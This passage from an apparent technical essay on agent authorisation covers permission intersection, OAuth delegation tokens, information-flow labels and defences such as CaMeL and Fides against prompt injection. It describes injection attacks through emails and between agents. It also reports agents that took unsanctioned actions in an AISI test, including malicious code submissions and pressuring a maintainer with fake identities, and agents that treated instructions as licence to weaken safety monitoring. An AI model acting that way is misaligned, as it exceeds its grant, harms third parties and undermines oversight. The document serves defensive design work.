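| A grant for this task only | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The 28 folders in the second row make a confused deputy possible, because the agent can open them for a user who can't. The intersection removes all 28, along with 188 of the folders that the agent could have reached under impersonation. It leaves seven folders that the task doesn't need. The user is entitled to open these but didn't mean to give the agent access to them, and the rule doesn't take into account what the user meant to permit. If one of the two folders the task needs had been outside the intersection, the task would have failed. Somebody would probably have fixed this by widening the agent's account, which would also have let the agent open that folder for every other user entitled to it.

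The sets also need to contain permissions, not just folder names. Otherwise, an agent with write access to a folder could write to it for a user who has only read access.

In May 2026, the software company Red Hat published a demonstration of the rule with three users, four agents and five documents. Four of the documents each belong to a different department, and the fifth is public. A policy engine outside the agents works out which departments the user and the agent have in common, and allows or denies the request. The agents hold no tokens and do no checks, so a manipulated model has no token to leak.

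Red Hat works through the case of Bob, who belongs to Finance and Admin and can open three documents directly. When he uses an agent called summarizer-tech, which covers Finance and Engineering, he can get only the finance report and the public document. Applying the rule to every pairing gives these totals:

| User | Directly | summarizer-hr (HR) | summarizer-tech (Finance, Engineering) | reviewer-ops (Engineering, Admin) | reviewer-general (all) |
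|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice (Engineering, Finance) | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Bob (Finance, Admin) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Carol (HR) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Because the rule takes an intersection of permissions, no agent gives anyone more access than they have directly. The demonstration makes the rule look stricter than it would be in a real company, because each department has only one document. In a finance department with 10,000 files, Bob's agent would get access to all of them to summarise one report, since the engine compares departments, not files.

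Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, likewise want the system to check every action against both the agent's own identity and the authority it has inherited. They would reuse an organisation's existing rules about people and documents, because listing every action an agent might take is infeasible. That makes the rule easier to adopt, but if an employee already has too much access, the authority the agent inherits from them will include the excess.

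The rule also depends on identifying the user correctly. In January 2026, ServiceNow, which makes software for managing IT requests and other office workflows, disclosed a flaw in its AI platform. According to the company's entry in MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), a public vulnerability record, the flaw let someone who had not signed in impersonate another user and do anything that user was entitled to do. The entry rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity and lists an AI agents product and a virtual-agent interface among the affected software. ServiceNow had fixed its hosted systems in October 2025, and eSecurity Planet's *ServiceNow AI Flaw Allows Unauthenticated User Impersonation* reported that the company had seen no active exploitation.

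If a service had calculated the intersection of the user's and the agent's permissions during such an attack, it would have used the wrong user's permissions, but the agent's permissions would still have limited the attacker's access. For example, an attacker posing as an administrator with access to 5,000 folders could reach at most 40 of them through an agent whose own account could open only 40. Under pure impersonation, the attacker could have reached all 5,000.

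### What a delegation token records

A service must be able to identify both parties to apply the intersection rule. The standard by Jones and colleagues provides a way to give it this information by extending OAuth, which lets people give an application access to their accounts elsewhere without sharing a password. An authorisation server issues tokens, and the service that holds the data accepts them.

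In a token exchange, the agent's software sends the server a token that represents the user. It can also send a second token that represents the agent, and specify the service and scope it needs. The server checks these and returns a new token. If the request includes only the user's token, the result can only be impersonation. If it includes both, the server can issue a token whose "sub" field identifies the user and whose "act" (actor) field identifies the agent.

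The "may_act" field comes earlier, in the user's original token, and names a party that may become the actor. When the report assistant asks to act for the user, the server can check this field and refuse if it names a different party. The field doesn't limit what the named party may do for the user.

If the assistant passes work to the reviewing agent, another token exchange puts the reviewer's name in the "act" field and nests the assistant's name inside it. The user's token might, for example, have a scope that covers reading files, which the document store applies together with the user's permissions.

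| Token | "sub" | "act" | Scope | Folders within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | User | None | Read files | 200 |
| After the first exchange | User | Assistant | Read files | 200 |
| After the second exchange | User | Reviewer, with the assistant nested inside | Read files | 200 |

Each exchange adds a name to the record, but that doesn't reduce what the token permits. Access narrows only if the server also reduces the scope or the document store looks up what each named party may do. The standard allows a server to issue a narrower token and suggests scopes and short lifetimes as protection against abuse, but it doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one.

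It also requires the document store to base access decisions only on the token's main fields and the current actor. Earlier actors named in the token are "informational only". In the last row, the store could therefore intersect the user's permissions with the reviewer's, but it could not also apply the assistant's limit of 40 folders. According to a 2026 proposal submitted to the IETF, the body that maintains internet standards, token exchange doesn't define how to preserve and validate the path across several exchanges. This matters more when authority passes along a chain of agents.

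Exchanging a token also doesn't invalidate the original, so an agent that exchanges a broad token for a narrow one can keep using the broad one until it expires. The narrow token therefore adds little protection unless the harness or a gateway performs the exchange and withholds the original from the agent.

Red Hat builds its tokens on the same standard but reverses the fields, putting the agent in "sub" and the user in "act". This does no harm within the demonstration, because Red Hat's policy engine intersects the permissions of everyone in the chain. But it could expose data if another service read the same tokens according to the standard. Suppose Bob delegates to summarizer-tech, which delegates to reviewer-ops. The three have no department in common, so Red Hat's engine allows only the public document. In the reversed token Bob is an earlier actor, so a service that followed the standard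 would have to ignore his permissions. If it intersected only the two agents' permissions, it would find Engineering in common and release a roadmap that Bob cannot open. McGuinness (2026), in another proposal, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, observes that existing standards provide the components but no consistent way to represent an agent that acts for someone.

### Where the rule is hard to apply

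Suppose the report assistant runs overnight at the start of each quarter. Nobody is signed in, so there are no user permissions to include in the intersection. Red Hat's demonstration refuses any request without a user. Copilot Studio has the same problem. Microsoft warns that scheduled agents will fail if an administrator blocks makers' credentials, which gives administrators a strong reason to keep allowing them.

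A better solution is for the user to record a delegation in advance. OAuth supports this with refresh tokens, which let software obtain new access tokens after the original credential expires. Jones and colleagues mention jobs with no user present as a reason to issue refresh tokens. When the job runs, the service should intersect the agent's permissions with the user's current permissions, not those the user had when setting up the job, so that the assistant loses access to the records when the user does.

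That is the right outcome for a personal task, but perhaps not for a report that the company needs every quarter regardless of who is on the staff. In that case the assistant is acting for the finance department, so the department's permissions for this job should replace the user's in the formula. Someone still has to own and review that grant, or it will become one more account with standing access. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, by South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, lists lasting authority for unattended work and agents that serve several users among the problems still to be solved.

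Serving several users is easy as long as their requests stay separate. Say an agent and Priya can both open 12 folders, the agent and Tom can both open 9, and 5 folders are in both sets. The service should allow access to the 12 when the agent works for Priya and the 9 when it works for Tom. The agent must also clear what it read for Priya from its context before it answers Tom, because the document store won't check text that is already there.

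If Priya and Tom ask a question together in a shared channel, letting the agent use all 16 folders that at least one of them can open would let Tom learn from 7 that are closed to him, and Priya from 4 that are closed to her. Allowing only the 5 folders that both can open avoids this, but the agent may then be unable to answer a question that Priya could have answered alone. Adding people to the channel can shrink this common set but never enlarge it. Who may receive the answer also depends on more than the right to read the folders.

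Some services, like Hardy's compiler, are useful because they can do what their users cannot. A strict intersection of the compiler's permissions and the user's would have saved the billing file, but it would also have stopped the compiler from recording statistics for any user who could not write to the statistics file. In a recent example from Microsoft's support forum, Duffy (2026) wanted an agent to use Duffy's own read-only ServiceNow access to answer questions from colleagues who had no access. Changing the tool's credential setting made this possible.

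Microsoft recommends using the author's credentials for low-risk lookups, such as finding a support team's phone number by postcode, and the user's sign-in where data should reach only certain people. Duffy's agent falls between these two cases. Read-only access prevents colleagues from changing a record, but they may be able to ask about any record Duffy can read.

The intersection rule can accommodate such services if it applies to effects instead of the underlying reads and writes. The organisation could decide that every employee may learn the status of a support request but not read its contents. A tool would use its own account to run one fixed query and return only the status. The employee has permission for the effect and the tool has permission for the query, while the model never gets access to the rest of the record. However, someone has to decide which effects to allow and build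 a tool for each.

Account recovery is a hard case because people who are locked out cannot sign in to prove what they are entitled to do. The service has to use its own authority, and safety depends on the conditions attached to it. In 2026, one of those conditions failed at Meta, which had an AI-assisted tool that helped people locked out of Instagram and could have a password reset link emailed to them. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that the system didn't properly verify that the address a person supplied matched the one on the account. It therefore sent reset links to strangers, who could take over any account that didn't have two-factor authentication.

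According to the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), the breach affected 20,225 people in total. It began on 17 April, and Meta discovered it on 31 May. Meta told Nebraska that its figure for that state was an upper bound, because some people who reset their passwords may have been the real account owners. The total is probably an upper bound too.

Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) called the chatbot a confused deputy, with permission to change accounts but no training in how to verify their owners. The label fits, because the requesters had no right to the accounts and the chatbot used its own authority to act for them. The remark about training is less convincing, because Meta maintains in its letter that the tool worked as intended and blames a bug in separate code. If so, a better model would not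 have prevented the takeovers, and an ordinary web form that relied on the same code could have failed in the same way. Meta disabled the tool on the day it identified the attacks and committed to fixing the check on email addresses before restoring the tool.

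## Why permission to read is not permission to pass on

Even when a service applies exactly the right person's permissions, it settles only whether the agent may read something. Suppose the third-quarter records include a ledger that shows a loss of £2.3 million on one contract. The user may read the ledger, and so may two colleagues in finance, Priya and Tom. The report assistant needs it to calculate the quarter's totals, so the database is right to let it in. After that, the figure can leave in several ways:

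| Where the figure goes | How it gets there | Who could then see it |
|---|---|---|
| The draft summary | The assistant mentions the loss as background | Anyone who receives the draft |
| A tool argument | The assistant searches the web for advice on reporting "a £2.3 million contract loss" | The search company |
| The hosted service | The assistant uploads the ledger for analysis | The company that runs the service |
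| Long-term memory | The assistant saves a note for next quarter | Anyone the assistant later works for |
| A reply | The assistant answers Alice's question about the report | Alice |

None of these steps involves another read of the ledger, so a check on reading can't stop them.

A filter on outgoing text might catch "£2.3 million" but would miss "one contract wiped out a fifth of our profit". *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) points out that such filters can't determine whether a response derives from data its recipient may not read. Telling the model to be discreet is also unreliable. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that developers train most models to deal with one user at a time. It cites leakage rates of roughly 40% when models summarised multi-party meetings, despite explicit privacy instructions.

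### Labels and the join rule

In information-flow control, software outside the model attaches a label to data, copies the label to anything derived from that data, and checks it before anything leaves. A label usually has two parts, which *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) phrases as "who may observe this data?" and "what sources influenced this data?" The first records secrecy, and its simplest useful form is a list of permitted readers. The second records trustworthiness, often just as trusted or untrusted.

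In 1976 Dorothy Denning proposed arranging labels in a lattice. This is an ordering in which any two labels have a join, meaning the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. If a value *z* derives from *x* and *y*, then

label(*z*) = label(*x*) ⊔ label(*y*)

where ⊔ is the join. For lists of readers, the join is the intersection, since only someone who may read both sources may read what comes out of them. For trust, the result is untrusted if either source is.

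Suppose the assistant writes its summary from the ledger, from a sales table the company shares with its partner, and from a forecast that arrived by email.

| Data | Permitted readers | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Sales table | User, Priya, Tom, Alice | Trusted |
| Ledger | User, Priya, Tom | Trusted |
| Emailed forecast | User, Tom, Alice | Untrusted |
| Summary of all three | User, Tom | Untrusted |

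Alice can't receive the summary because of the ledger, and Priya can't because of the forecast. This holds even if the summary contains nothing from those sources, because the rule is based on what the model was given.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) use such labels for two checks in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. An agent may take a consequential action only if everything that influenced the decision is trusted, and it may send data only if every recipient is a permitted reader. If the assistant tries to send Alice the summary after reading the forecast, that action fails both checks.

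### Declassification and endorsement

The assistant can never finish the report under these rules alone, so flow control allows two controlled exceptions. Declassification releases specified data to people outside its label, and endorsement lets specified untrusted data count as trusted for a stated purpose. The user can declassify the summary by approving its exact text for Alice, which leaves the ledger as restricted as before. The user can endorse the forecast by confirming that it is genuine. Neither exception can replace the other, because a forecast may be genuine but secret, or shareable but forged.

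In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe an email that lists ten tasks, each requiring a consequential action. Endorsing the email once replaces ten separate approvals. They left declassification out of their system because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation, and a person can judge that better for each message than for a whole document.

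Costa and colleagues also relax the two checks for tools that send data. A message may go out if either the decision to send it came from a trusted context or every recipient is a permitted reader. An attacker then can't cause a release, and they reason that any release from a trusted context can be assumed to be intentional. That assumption is reasonable for attacks but not for mistakes. The report assistant's accidental attachment of the raw records to Alice's message could have happened without any untrusted text, and the relaxed rule would then have let the message go. Kolluri and colleagues accept that flow control can't guarantee safety against a model's own errors. An organisation worried about those errors should apply the recipient check every time and require a person to declassify anything that fails it.

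### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the model that plans away from the data. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a Python program for the task. It never sees what the tools return.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores each tool's result in a variable.
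3. Where the task needs someone to read text, the program passes the variable to a quarantined model, which has no tools.
4. The interpreter records which values each new value depends on, and checks those dependencies against a security policy before every tool call.

For the report, the program would fetch the records, have the quarantined model summarise them, and send the summary to Alice. If the forecast contains a request to copy Bob, the quarantined model may repeat it in the summary, but the program has no line that sends anything to Bob. The dependency check covers a different danger, that the summary could reveal data Alice isn't permitted to read. The interpreter records that the summary depends on the ledger, so a policy based on permitted readers would stop the message until someone declassified it.

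The second protection depends on policies. *Language-Based Agent Control* notes that without them, CaMeL performs no data-flow checks. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies, so their results show how well it resists hijacking but not whether it keeps secrets. They split the AgentDojo tasks among several cooperating agents and ran 949 attacks against each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Two older models account for most of the improvement. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that stronger attacks, which adapt to their target, have beaten every frontier model tested elsewhere.

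All the attacks that still succeeded did so where one agent passed work to another. The first agent put untrusted text into its instructions to the second, whose privileged model then treated that text as a request from its user. A revised version, multi-CaMeL, sends such text through a separate channel that the second agent's privileged model can't read, and no attack succeeded against this version.

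The main drawback is that the planner must write its program without seeing the data it will handle. On 112 professional tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Other teams report much worse results. *AgentSys* (2026) found that CaMeL with GPT-4o-mini stopped every attack but completed only 29.97% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, and *Agent-Sentry* (2026) found that it completed 31.0% and blocked 99.3% of attacks. Both papers were promoting rival systems, and GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, so the figures from Peters-Gill and colleagues are probably a better guide to how much CaMeL lowers task completion now.

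### Fides

Fides, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model plan one step at a time and see some of the data. It keeps a label for the whole context, which is the join of the labels of everything the model has read. Reading a single untrusted email would make the context untrusted and block most later actions. To avoid this, when a result would make the label more restrictive, Fides stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.

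The model then has three options. It can pass the variable to a tool unread. It can have a quarantined model extract information from the variable or summarise it, which produces another labelled variable. Or it can open the variable and accept the more restrictive label for the rest of the session. CaMeL lacks this last option, and some tasks require it. For example, an agent told to carry out the tasks on a to-do list can't write its program before reading the list.

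Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks completed in each environment and the number of attacks that succeeded after the researchers removed misjudged cases.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
| Fides, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 21 |
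| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| Fides, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

Averaged over the four environments, the checks cut the basic agent's completion rate from 84% to 42%, and hiding data raised it to 50%. With o1, a stronger model, Fides's lead over the basic agent with checks grew from 8 points to 16. The zeros in the last column slightly overstate the protection, because the researchers labelled as untrusted every field that any attack in the benchmark targets. An organisation labelling its own data won't know which fields future attacks will target.

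Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparing Fides with an unchecked agent is unfair, because nobody should let an unchecked agent act without supervision. They measured the share of tasks each agent could finish without any approval. With o3-mini, a basic agent that needs approval for every consequential action finished 24.3%, and Fides finished 50.1%. Prudentia, their successor to Fides, tells the model about the labels and rules so that it can plan around them, and finished 59.1%.

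Fides can also use many more tokens than an undefended agent. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tested CaMeL and Fides on tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen. The CaMeL version added 1.88 times the undefended agent's tokens. The Fides version added 29.6 times, because it resent the full history to the planner at every step.

The context label and the variables don't cover what an agent reveals through its choice of actions. Suppose the assistant uses the hosted service only when a contract has lost more than £2 million. The company that runs the service could infer a large loss from the call itself, even if the assistant uploads nothing secret. This resembles the scheduling assistant that revealed a confidential interview through the slot it offered. Costa and colleagues deliberately leave such leaks out of their guarantee. Preventing these leaks would require blocking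 any tool with publicly visible effects once the agent had used a tool that might read something secret.

### Labels on files

The newest system in this line, *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), covers the command line, where one command can start several programs and nobody can reliably predict what they will do. Flowsh runs each command in a sandbox and records which files and network sources it actually reads. It holds back changes to files until it has checked them, and it checks each network request before sending it. It also stores labels with the files, so if the assistant saves a note about the £2.3 million loss, the note is still restricted when a new session opens it three months later.

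The researchers compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that requested approval for anything it couldn't guarantee was safe. On 17 office-style tasks, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals, and its completion rate was 9.7 points lower.

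### Answering in a shared channel

South and colleagues describe a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a chat channel. The agent acts with the officer's permissions, so it could post salaries to people who aren't allowed to see them. As when Priya and Tom asked a question together, the agent should use only what everyone in the channel may read.

The join rule puts this in a form that software can check, because an answer's permitted readers are the people who may read all of its sources. If the sources are *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, *R*(*s*) is the set of people who may read source *s*, and *V* is everyone who can see the channel, the agent may post the answer only if

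*V* ⊆ *R*(*s*₁) ∩ … ∩ *R*(*s*ₙ)

If only the officer and Priya may read the payroll file, the agent may use it in a channel that only those two can see, or in a private message to either of them.

Designers can apply this rule when the agent sends the message, as Costa and colleagues do, or before the model reads anything, as Liu (2026) does in *Authorization Before Context*. Liu's version is easier to trust, because a model can't leak what it never received. But it also rules out harmless uses. For example, the agent couldn't check whether salaries were within budget and post "yes", even if the officer were willing to declassify that answer.

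Early filtering also helps when someone outside the company can influence the conversation. Bhatt and colleagues consider an employee who uses an assistant to draft a reply to an email containing hidden instructions. The instructions make the assistant include confidential data in the draft, disguised so that the employee doesn't notice it during review. If the assistant retrieves only documents that both correspondents may read, the draft can't leak data that the outsider isn't allowed to see.

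*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) extends the rule to what an agent remembers. Each note carries a record of the audience present when the agent wrote it, and the audience for a summary that can't be split up is limited to people in the audience of every source. In a test on 10,000 synthetic conversation histories, ordinary retrieval by relevance put forbidden items into 82% of the contexts it assembled. With the rule in place, none of 200,000 contexts contained any, as the design guarantees if the code is correct. More surprisingly, the rule also improved retrieval. Because forbidden items no longer took up places, the top five results contained 97% of the relevant evidence that the audience was entitled to, against 67% for ordinary retrieval.

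The rule's drawback is that it withholds some useful answers, which that test didn't count. If the officer tells Priya and Tom the same thing in separate conversations, the agent won't repeat it when both are present, because neither note has an audience that includes them both. Liu accepts this rather than have software guess who already knows what. Bhatt and colleagues met the same drawback when customising models on company documents, because a person may use such a model only if they may read every document it was trained on. A model for the whole company can therefore be trained only on documents everyone there may read, and adding more sensitive material reduces the number of people who may use it.

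Changes in membership also matter:

| Time | Who can see the channel | May the agent use the payroll file? |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The officer and Priya | Yes |
| 10:05 | Tom joins | No |
| 10:20 | Tom leaves | Yes |
| 10:30 | Someone the system can't identify joins | No, only public data |

Liu's design rechecks the audience before every call to the model, so each change takes effect at the next call. But if the channel shows its history to newcomers, Tom can scroll back at 10:05 and read the answer from 10:00. To prevent that, the system would have to count everyone who might join later as a recipient, which in an open channel could mean the whole company. If Priya loses access to the payroll file, the system also has to remove her from the audience of every note based on it, though it can't take back what she has already read.

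### Confidential email in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Labels protect data only if every route to the data checks them. Microsoft lets organisations mark emails and files as confidential and set a policy that stops its Copilot Chat assistant from processing them. In early 2026 the assistant summarised some of those emails anyway. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers first reported the fault on 21 January. In an advisory on 3 February, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Items in other folders did not appear to be affected.

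Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026) reported that Microsoft had deployed a fix worldwide and maintained that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. If that is right, the identity boundary held, since people received summaries only of emails they could have opened themselves. The data boundary failed, because the organisation had decided that the assistant should not process those emails for anyone. None of these reports documents a leak to an outsider. However, a summary in a chat window is easy to paste into a message, and unless the software copies the email's label to the summary, the next check will have no label to act on.

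### Labels that spread too far

A context label can only become more restrictive, so an agent that reads widely may end up unable to share anything with anyone. In the Fides test, this halved the number of tasks the basic agent completed. Hiding data in variables helps, as does counting only the files a command actually read, which Flowsh does. An agent can also start a new session for unrelated work.

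The remaining difficulty is that a language model mixes its sources. Once the ledger and the sales table are in the same context, any sentence the model writes might depend on either, so the safe assumption is that it depends on both. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests softer labels that estimate how much information an output carries about each source. *GIF* (2026) estimates the dependence between individual tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. A summary estimated to contain almost no information about the ledger could then go to Alice without special permission. But an estimate can be wrong, and *GIF* also evaluates letting a language model make the final decision about what to release, which gives up the certainty that made labels attractive.

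### Who decides on release

Labels can show that the summary depends on the ledger, but not whether Alice should be given the summary. Several systems try to automate part of that decision. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a separate model compares the proposed output with the protected records and passes it only if the two are unrelated. That may suit an assistant that should never discuss the records, but the check would block this summary, because a faithful summary is always related to its sources.

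Fides also lets a policy treat a yes-or-no answer more leniently than free text, because the answer carries only one bit of information. Costa and colleagues describe this option but did not include it in their main tests. Ten such answers are still enough for Alice to find the loss exactly if she knows that it is a multiple of £10,000 and below £10 million. Zhou and Zhang point out that even one bit can disclose too much, because a "yes" to whether a draft is approved for external release can lead the system to send out the whole draft. The system must therefore also check that whoever answered had the authority to approve the draft.

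For the report, the user's grant already permits disclosing the summary to Alice, but the enforcement point still has to tie that permission to the exact text the user approved. Otherwise, a later draft of the summary could disclose the £2.3 million figure to Alice under a valid declassification.

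## What an agent may do without asking

Even if the report assistant is allowed to read the records and the label on its summary *S* allows Alice to receive it, someone still has to decide whether the assistant can send *S* immediately or must wait for the user to confirm.

### Permission, autonomy and capability

An agent has permission for an action if the rules allow it. It has autonomy over the action if it may go ahead without a new human decision. It has the capability if it can in fact do it, given its tools and the skill of its model. (This is the everyday meaning of the word, not Hardy's, in which a capability is a reference that carries a right.) An agent can have any of these without the others:

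| Action | Permission | Autonomy | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the approved records | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Send *S* to Alice | Yes | No, the user confirms first | Yes |
| Correct an error in the sales table | Yes | Yes | No, the database tool can't write |
| Copy *S* to Bob | No | No | Yes, the mail account accepts any address |

The last row is the dangerous one. Unless an enforcement point checks recipients, only the model's own judgement keeps *S* from Bob.

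More autonomy means more risk even when permissions stay the same. Suppose the assistant prepares 200 messages a quarter and attaches the wrong file to two of them. If the user checks every message and notices 80% of the mistakes, an average of 0.4 bad messages go out. If the assistant may send without asking, both do, although its mail account has exactly the same permissions as before. More generally, if an agent proposes *n* actions, a share *p* of them would do harm, and a reviewer catches a share *c* of the harmful ones, the expected number of harmful actions is

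*n* × *p* × (1 − *c*)

Removing the review sets *c* to zero. It probably also raises *n*, because the agent no longer waits for answers. But if the reviewer was catching very little, removing the review makes little difference.

Capability can raise the risk too, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a test in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI gave the agents open internet access to download tools and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

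In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project. It then created fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real-world harm.

Agents could message strangers without a person's approval, using the internet connection that AISI had provided for downloading tools. No agent broke out of its sandbox. AISI had judged the same access an acceptable risk with earlier models and concedes that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

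These figures are a poor guide to how often agents do this in ordinary use. A single agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort. In some runs, the prompt wrongly implied that the challenge couldn't be solved within the rules, though agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs. AISI can't yet say how far the agents treated the exercise as fiction.

### Choosing within a grant and enlarging it

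When an agent stops to ask, a yes can either settle a detail that the grant left open or enlarge the grant. For example, a yes to "Send this version to Alice now?" settles the version and timing, while a yes to "Copy Bob as well?" adds a recipient. Both questions may appear in the same dialog box with the same button.

A user who clicks "always allow" approves the command on the screen and every later command that fits the same pattern. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover any script in a language such as Python, and such a script can do almost anything a shell command can. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026)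 point out that clicking "always allow" only widens an agent's scope, because agent products have no principled way to narrow it again.

Under Zhou and Zhang's approach, several tool calls may carry out one decision, so the user's approval of *S* could cover attaching the file, addressing the message and sending it, as long as the conditions of that approval still hold. A request to enlarge the grant should be made separately and state what extra access the agent would get and whether a less intrusive alternative exists.

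Software has difficulty distinguishing between kinds of approval. Claude Code's auto mode replaces most prompts with a second model that decides whether to let each action through. In a test reported in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this model missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) had not agreed to let it overwrite the code's history. In October 2026, ABC News reported that OpenAI had described agents that treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

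### When the user has no right to approve

Suppose the assistant asks whether to attach the ledger to Alice's message, and the user clicks yes. The user is allowed to read the ledger, but under company policy only the finance director may release it to outsiders.

The click can't authorise the release, because the user has no such authority to pass on. Let *G* be the current grant, *U* the effects the user may authorise and *P* the effects that policy allows. An approval can add an effect *e* to *G* only if

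*e* ∈ *U* ∩ *P*

The enforcement point should therefore refuse the release or pass the question to the finance director. If it accepts the click, the assistant becomes a confused deputy, because someone with no right to make the disclosure can make it using the assistant's mail access. The log will also contain an approval, so an auditor may well assume the release was authorised.

Refusing the assistant does little to stop a determined employee, who could paste the ledger into an email anyway. But other users may click yes because they reasonably assume that the system would not offer a forbidden choice. Accepting the click also helps an attacker, who would only need to inject an instruction that makes the assistant ask the question, then rely on a hurried user to agree.

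Sometimes neither the user nor the agent knows whose approval an action needs. In a case adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. If the agent had first asked "Delete this job?", the user might have agreed even if the job belonged to a colleague. Checking who owned the job would have caught that mistake.

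*Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which 26% were comfortable letting AI grant or revoke access permissions unsupervised. An agent with that power could pass any check against its current permissions by changing them first.

### Evidence and authority

The directory that lists Alice as the partner contact and the retrieved document with the instruction to copy Bob both contain information relevant to the report. Zhou and Zhang argue that whether to trust a source depends on the decision. An agent may use a source as evidence for a decision even if the source has no authority over that decision.

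| Source | What it may contribute | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved document | Facts for the summary | Choose or add recipients |
| Company directory | The identity and address of "the partner contact" | Add recipients |
| Manager's task list, if the user has authorised it | Instructions within a set of actions fixed in advance | Add actions to that set |
| Designated approver | Permission to release *S* | Permit releases outside the approver's own authority |

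Marking sources as trusted or untrusted would not be enough, because a source may be trusted for some purposes and not others. The company relies on its directory for addresses, not for decisions about who gets reports, so if someone adds "always copy her deputy" to Alice's entry, the assistant still shouldn't copy the deputy. The untrusted document may be right that Bob needs a copy, so the assistant can pass the suggestion to the user, who can enlarge the grant if authorized to do so.

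An agent can easily lose track of these roles when it rewrites what it has read. If the assistant makes a note that "the report goes to Alice and Bob", it can't tell from the note which name came from the directory and which from the document. Zhou and Zhang suggest linking each claim to its source and recording which decisions that source may influence.

Auto mode uses a blunter method. The model that checks each action sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls or the agent's explanations. A claim in a retrieved document that the user has authorised Bob therefore can't directly affect the checker's decision. But the checker also lacks useful evidence. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job by its number, the checker can't determine whether the agent found the number in a search or made it up.

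Anthropic varied how much information the checker received. It became worse at catching actions that went too far when it also saw the agent's explanations and the tool results. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

### Two plans for the same report

An agent has often settled how much authority it will need before it asks anyone anything, because it has already picked a plan. Zhou and Zhang express this as a condition on planning. For a goal *g*, let Π<sub>*q*</sub>(*g*) be the set of plans that reach a required quality *q*. Let *A*(π) be the permissions that a plan π needs, and let *G* now stand for the permissions available under the current grant. The agent should look for a plan

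π ∈ Π<sub>*q*</sub>(*g*) such that *A*(π) ⊆ *G*

For the report, one plan analyses the approved records locally. The other retrieves a broader dataset and sends it to the hosted service.

| Permission | In *G*? | Local plan | Hosted plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the approved records | Yes | Needed | Needed |
| Run an analysis on the company's machines | Yes | Needed | |
| Read the broader dataset | No | | Needed |
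| Upload data to the hosted service | No | | Needed |
| Show the draft to the reviewing agent | Yes | Needed | Needed |
| Send *S* to Alice | Yes | Needed | Needed |

All four permissions that the local plan needs are in *G*, so it meets the condition. The hosted plan needs five, two of which are outside *G*, so it does not.

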